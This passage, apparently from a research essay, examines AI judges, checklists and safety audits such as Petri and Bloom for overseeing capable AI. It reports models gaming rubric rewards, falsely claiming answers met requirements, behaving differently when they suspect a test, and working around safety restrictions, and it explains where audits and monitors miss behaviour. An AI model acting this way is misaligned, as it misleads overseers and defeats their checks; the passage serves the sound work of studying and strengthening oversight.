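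This evidence bears only indirectly on the earlier studies, whose experts had far more information and reached a diagnosis together. Experts with that much information can agree very closely. In *Screening efficiency of the Mood and Feelings Questionnaire (MFQ)*, two senior clinicians independently diagnosed 30 young Swedish outpatients from all the available information. Their kappa was 0.92 for depression, and they agreed completely on ADHD, behaviour disorders and anxiety. But that information included a standardised diagnostic interview, so their agreement is not evidence against using structure.

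Expert panels also vary in quality. Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues warn in *The LEADING guideline* (2025) that combining experts with many sources of information doesn't guarantee a valid diagnosis. They checked 30 published studies that used such methods against 20 reporting standards. On average, each standard was missing from a third of the studies, and readers often couldn't tell how the experts had reached their conclusions.

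The ceiling formula gives a rough idea of how much the experts' unreliability could explain. When both measures contain random error, their correlation can't exceed:

√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If structured interviews have a reliability of 0.69, the average from the 2026 meta-analysis of repeated interviews, and the experts are only as reliable as single doctors reading a case (0.48), the ceiling is √(0.69 × 0.48) ≈ 0.58. Kappa and alpha aren't exactly the reliabilities that the formula requires, but the observed values of 0.18 and 0.21 are far below this ceiling. Random disagreement among experts is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. The two methods seem to differ systematically, either in the information they use or in their criteria for schizophrenia.

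That still doesn't show that the experts were right. In both hospital studies, the expert diagnosis drew on the conversational interview that Nordgaard's group recommends. If that kind of interview finds too much schizophrenia, the experts would have made the same error, and the structured interview would have seemed to miss real cases when it disagreed with them. The patients' later course would be a more independent test. Eijsbroek and colleagues note that Spitzer, who had promoted structured interviews, himself proposed checking them against expert diagnoses based on information collected over time.

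Evaluators of AI judges face the same problem whenever their gold labels are expert opinions, such as ratings of an essay's quality or a scientific paper's significance. They can at least have several experts label the work independently, then report how well the experts agree with each other and how well the judge agrees with the experts.

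## What reproducible verdicts can contribute to overseeing more capable AI

Experts can supply gold labels only for work that they understand and have time to read. AI systems now produce a lot of work that experts either don't understand or don't have time to read. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising such work, often with help from other AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two standard definitions: making effective use of limited human oversight (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) and supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs (Bowman and colleagues, 2022). Checklists help more when experts lack time than when they lack the skill to judge the work.

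Researchers have proposed several methods for what *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as a weaker system supervising a stronger one. In a debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a person judges the arguments. In recursive reward modelling, people train models to help with evaluation, and those models help to supervise more capable ones. Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of only the result. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for debate is mostly theoretical, the evidence for process reward models comes mainly from mathematics and programming, and it is too early to rank the methods for working agents. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there is no known documented case of a leading laboratory using such a protocol in production. However, AI judges with written standards are already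 used in safety testing. Anthropic has used one in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

### The argument for structured verdicts

The case for checklists in oversight has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can't review everything that AI systems do.
2. They must therefore delegate some of the review to AI, and they should rely on a delegated verdict only if somebody else can check it.
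3. A defined scope, separate checks and a fixed scoring rule let another party repeat a verdict and find the source of a disagreement.
4. Structure therefore makes delegated review more trustworthy.

People can't review everything, and Anthropic gives this as its reason for building Petri. In this tool, one model (the auditor) tests a second (the target) by playing the user and simulating the surroundings, and a third model judges the conversation. A test with Petri's second version produced 362 conversations for each target. If a person needed 20 minutes to read each one, reading them all would take about 120 hours per target.

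A person could read a random sample instead, but this works well only for common failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 300 completions would contain such a case about 3% of the time (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03).

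Requiring that somebody else can check each delegated verdict is too strong. People trust a pocket calculator without repeating its sums because it has a good record, and a free-form AI judge could earn trust the same way by matching gold labels. On the human-labelled answers in Asgari's study, the free-form judge was more accurate than the same judge with ten generic checks. But a good record is evidence only about work that resembles the test set, and more capable AI will produce work that differs from it.

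If an outsider runs the same model with the same saved checks and gets the same verdict, this mainly shows that the first party reported its result honestly and didn't pick the best of several runs. That is useful when a company assesses its own product, but it doesn't show that the verdict is correct, because a mistake in the checks, or in how the model reads them, will recur. To find such a mistake, the outsider needs a different judge, different checks or new evidence.

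Structuring verdicts as checklists helps most by showing where judges disagree. Suppose two judges each answer ten checks about 1,000 storage reports and give the same answer 95% of the time. A person settling the differences has to review 500 of the 10,000 answers, and each concerns one named issue, such as the old keys. With free-form verdicts, the person would have to read every disputed report in full and work out what the judges disagreed about. Debate also aims to narrow what a person has to decide. But comparing the judges' answers doesn't reveal mistakes they both make, and models share many of their errors.

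The conclusion therefore holds if "trustworthy" means that people can find and correct a mistake once they suspect one, but not if it means that the verdict is likely to be right.

### When the AI knows more than the checklist's author

The hand-written checks for the cloud companies missed every omission their author hadn't anticipated, even though those reports were short and came with a full inventory. A person who writes checks for work beyond their understanding will anticipate fewer omissions.

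In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of how much it helps to know a good answer before writing the checks. They trained a small model on medical questions, using an AI judge's ratings as the reward, and varied what the judge received. When given a checklist, the judge read all the checks and gave one overall rating. The table shows the trained models' scores on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians.

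| What the judge received during training | Score |
|---|---:|
| No checklist or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A checklist that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A checklist that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A checklist that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model given a reference answer wrote checks about as useful as those written by people. Without the reference answer, its checks were almost 4 points worse, though still much better than no checklist. On tasks that no expert can do, there may be no reference answer.

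Asgari and colleagues point out that a checklist revised by the same family of models it grades can also come to reflect that family's standard, even if nobody trains a model against the checklist.

Checking work often takes less skill than producing it. A person who couldn't design a storage system can still see whether a folder is public. Process reward models have done best where each step has a verifiable answer, but open-ended work by AI agents often lacks such steps. A checklist can therefore help people check work beyond its author's expertise when that work divides into parts that a person or a program can verify separately.

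Even then, the whole can fail when every part passes. Suppose one setting lets all employees read a folder and another lets outside contractors create employee accounts. Each setting might pass its own check, but together they let outsiders read the folder. Asking the judge whether anything else is wrong could catch this, if the judge is capable enough. But if the judge says no, a person less capable than the judge has little way to tell whether that is true.

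### Measuring accuracy with partial labels

Gold labels become scarce on the same difficult tasks. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes using "complementary" labels, which identify incorrect answers. For example, a heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease.

In a simple version, each question has four possible answers, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the AI's answer is wrong, there is a one-in-three chance that the expert has ruled out that very answer. An evaluator can therefore estimate:

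accuracy = 1 − 3 × share of the AI's answers that experts ruled out

If experts ruled out 10% of the answers, the estimated accuracy is 70%, even though nobody has identified any right answers. With 100 questions, the standard error of this estimate is about 9 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for full labels, so the evaluator would need about four times as many partial labels for the same precision. The paper also combines a few full labels with many partial ones.

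The calculation overestimates the AI's accuracy if experts mostly rule out obviously wrong answers, because the AI would avoid those answers too. This version also needs a fixed set of possible answers, so it can't measure how many weaknesses a reviewer overlooked if nobody knows what the weaknesses are.

### Checklists as training rewards

Checklists can be used to improve a model, as well as to assess its work, by serving as a training reward. Gunjal and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, over training with an overall rating and no checklist. The judge that supplied the rewards also graded the HealthBench answers, which may have inflated that gain. The gain on the science test is less open to this doubt because multiple-choice questions have fixed correct answers.

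But a model can learn to pass the checks without gaining the quality they are meant to measure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on medical checklists and scored it in two ways. The first score used HealthBench's detailed criteria, which resemble those in the training checklists. The second measured appropriateness, using criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

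| Model | Detailed criteria | Appropriateness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum of checks | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on groups of checks | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After ordinary training, the model's answers were four times as long as before and sometimes buried the important advice. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. A developer who looked only at the first score would think the training had improved the model.

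This happens largely because the weighted sum lets easy checks make up for a crucial one. Suppose a checklist has ten equally weighted checks, one of which is whether the answer says when to seek urgent care. An answer that omits this but passes the other nine checks scores 0.9. An answer that includes it and passes five others scores 0.6, so training favours the worse answer. In the last row of the table, a group of related checks counted only if the answer passed all of them and avoided a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. This helped, but appropriateness stayed well below that of the untrained model, which gave cautious answers that met few of the detailed criteria.

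The damage depended on the subject. Two AI judges, neither of which saw a checklist, compared answers from before and after ordinary training. Both usually preferred the answers from before training in medicine, but preferred those from after training at least 98% of the time in creative and practical writing. The judges disagreed on which answers were better in science.

An overall rating was harder to exploit than a fixed sum in this experiment. When the judge read the same medical checks as one list and gave a single score, training recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results with a single score. Making verdicts reproducible can therefore conflict with providing a good training signal, because a fixed rule makes a verdict easier to repeat but also makes it easier for a model to learn what each check is worth.

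Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate the judge's mistakes from the checklist's gaps in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. At regular intervals, they took the checks that a model had newly passed and asked three stronger judges whether it really passed them. When a weak judge supplied the reward for medical answers, the share of these passes that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

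Using a stronger judge in training did not fix the checklist's flaws. When the panel used the checklist, it preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the checklist, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and less concise. About 90% of the weight in the checklists was for including particular content, and only about 9% was for being correct or avoiding a problem. That imbalance could explain the result, though the experiment didn't vary the weights to test this. The panel's verdicts without the checklist aren't ground truth either.

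Checklists can also stop distinguishing between answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reported that late in one training run, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of questions. The model had also become more likely to claim that its answers met the requirements when the requested explanation was missing. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that scores on unfamiliar tasks rose and then fell, and proposed training on a changing subset of the checks.

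Developers should keep some oversight checks out of training. In the medical experiment, the physicians' criteria revealed the damage because training had never rewarded the model for meeting them. Once developers train a model on an audit's checklist, a higher score on that checklist is weaker evidence that the model has become safer.

### How safety audits define and test their judges

Current safety audits use defined scopes and written standards, but few yes-or-no checks. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation of the current version of Petri, lists 38 dimensions, including unprompted flattery and awareness of being tested. The judge scores each from 1 to 10 and must cite the messages that justify the score. An outsider who disputes a score can start from those messages, but two judges may still disagree about whether the same behavior is a 5 or a 6.

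Some audits define what their score levels mean. Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 measures whether the model treats a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the definitions. A 1 means that readings of the model's internal workings show no sign of this awareness, 2 to 5 means weak evidence or no connection to anything the model did, and 6 or higher means a connection to a specific choice or action. These definitions give judges a basis for deciding which side of the audit's reported cutoff a case falls on.

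Bloom is a tool from Anthropic that generates many scenarios to measure how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. To test how well AI judges match people, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 AI judges. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked the conversations most like the people did, with a correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Agreement was best for very low and very high scores, which is useful because Bloom usually counts a behaviour as present at 7 or above.

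With only 40 conversations, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.74 to 0.93 for the higher correlation. The conversations covered 12 behaviours, with three or four for each, which is too few to show that the judge is reliable on any one behaviour. The researchers refined the judge's instructions by studying mistakes that the two Claude models made, which probably helped those models do best.

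Bloom's developers also tested it on models whose behaviour they knew in advance. They instructed models to show ten different quirks, hid those instructions from the judge, and compared the results with the same models' normal behaviour. Bloom distinguished the quirky models from the normal ones in nine of the ten cases. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model showed about as much. As with planted defects, evaluators know the correct labels because they created the behaviour themselves, but they can only run this kind of test for behaviours they know how to produce.

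The audits report several kinds of variation:

- **Repeated scoring.** Gupta and colleagues had judges score each of 50 conversations five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5 varied much more.
- **Repeated conversations.** Scenarios that nearly always or almost never produced the behaviour gave steady results. Those in between varied a lot, much like close calls between two verdicts.
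- **The model that runs the test.** For one quirk, most models that played the user found a difference of about 6 points between the quirky and the normal model. GPT-5 found a difference of 1 point, although the judge was the same.

The last result means that an audit can miss a behaviour even with a perfect judge, because the conversation never brings it out.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Two auditor models each ran 181 scenarios, and each judge scored every conversation only once, so the design can't measure variation between runs of the same judge. This gave 1,086 scores per target on each dimension, which Anthropic reports as averages with 95% confidence intervals. The scores are far from independent, because they all come from the same 181 scenarios. Anthropic advises using the results mainly to compare models, because the absolute scores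 depend on how many scenarios could bring out each behaviour.

Some evaluators have to test an audit without human labels. *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework*, which documents a tool called SimpleAudit, sets three requirements for this case. Scores must separate safe models from unsafe ones, vary mainly with the model under test, and stabilize over repeated runs. With the reliable combinations of judge and auditor, an unsafe model scored worse than a safe one in 89% to 100% of comparisons. About half of the variance came from the model under test, and ten runs brought scores to within about 1 point out of 100. Petri met the same requirements. An audit could meet all three and still miss a danger that none of its scenarios bring out, so the requirements test its responsiveness and reliability more than its coverage.

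Evaluators can also gain some assurance about a judge with little effort before an audit begins. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open tool from the research organisation RAND that generates tests for any combination of judge and rubric, including cases where ambiguous work might mislead the judge.

### What an outsider could re-run

Organizations outside the AI companies now have more control over the tools. Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other companies would regard its results as neutral. The UK's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. But Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in the September 2026 system card internally, and outsiders can't reproduce them exactly with public tools.

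| Audit | What an outsider has | What can change on a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Petri | Code, more than 170 scenarios and 38 scoring dimensions | The conversations and the scores |
| Bloom | Code and the settings for its published experiments | The scenarios, conversations and scores |
| Anthropic's internal audit | Published results and a smaller public tool in the same style | The outsider can't rerun the same audit |

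*Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card, describes an internal audit of about 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, more than six times as many as in the public tool, Petri 2.0. An outsider using Petri could test whether one Claude model still looks safer than another, but could not verify a particular figure in the system card.

Even with Petri, a different score on a rerun is hard to interpret, because the auditor, the target and the judge may all have behaved differently. If companies published the original conversations with their scores, an outsider could have another judge score the same conversations, and any difference would come from the judging. Companies may be unwilling to publish conversations about dangerous subjects, but they could share them with selected evaluators.

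Repeating an audit exactly can make it less useful. Public scenarios can end up in training data, and a model may then do well because it has seen them. Bloom reduces this risk by generating new scenarios, but two runs then measure slightly different things. Gupta and colleagues recommend always reporting the settings with the result. For single-turn tests, Bloom can also repeat the exact prompts.

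A reproducible result can still misrepresent how the model behaves in ordinary use. According to cheema, Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher for awareness of being tested in 43% of audit conversations, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the system card doesn't estimate how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If the model is more careful when it suspects a test, every judge could correctly give it a good score on every rerun, but those scores wouldn't show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. More realistic scenarios help somewhat. In Petri 2.0, they cut Claude models' expressed awareness of being tested by a median of 47%.

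### Dividing the work between checks, open review and people

Checklists suit failures that someone has already described. Anthropic's tools show how checklists can be combined with open review. Petri explores a wide range of situations and may turn up unexpected behaviour, and Bloom then measures how often it occurs. Similarly, an open reviewer might discover that the storage reports tend to omit old keys. The evaluator would confirm this, add a check about keys, and use it on every later report.

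A check added this way needs to be tested on both sound and flawed work, like any other check. The open review has to continue after the checklist grows, because otherwise the checklist would cover only past failures. An evaluator should expect more false findings from the open review, since it is meant to raise issues that nobody has defined yet. It makes sense to treat those findings as leads to investigate and keep them out of the pass-or-fail verdict until somebody has confirmed them.

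People can then concentrate on disputed and serious cases. In the first version of Petri, the judges passed the most concerning conversations to people. Disagreement between judges can also help identify cases for people to review, particularly if a checklist shows which answer the judges disagree about. Some disputes will come from an ambiguous check, and rewriting it may settle many later cases. Others will need an expert who can evaluate the work itself.

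People also need to review some cases on which the judges agree. If two judges assess 10,000 conversations and disagree about 500, people who review only those 500 will never find the errors that both judges made in the other 9,500. If they also review a random 300 of the agreed cases and find no mistakes, the true error rate among those cases could still be about 1.3%, or roughly 120 wrong verdicts, but without the sample they would have no estimate. The estimate depends on the reviewers' own judgement, so the sample helps least with work they can't evaluate even when they have time to read it.
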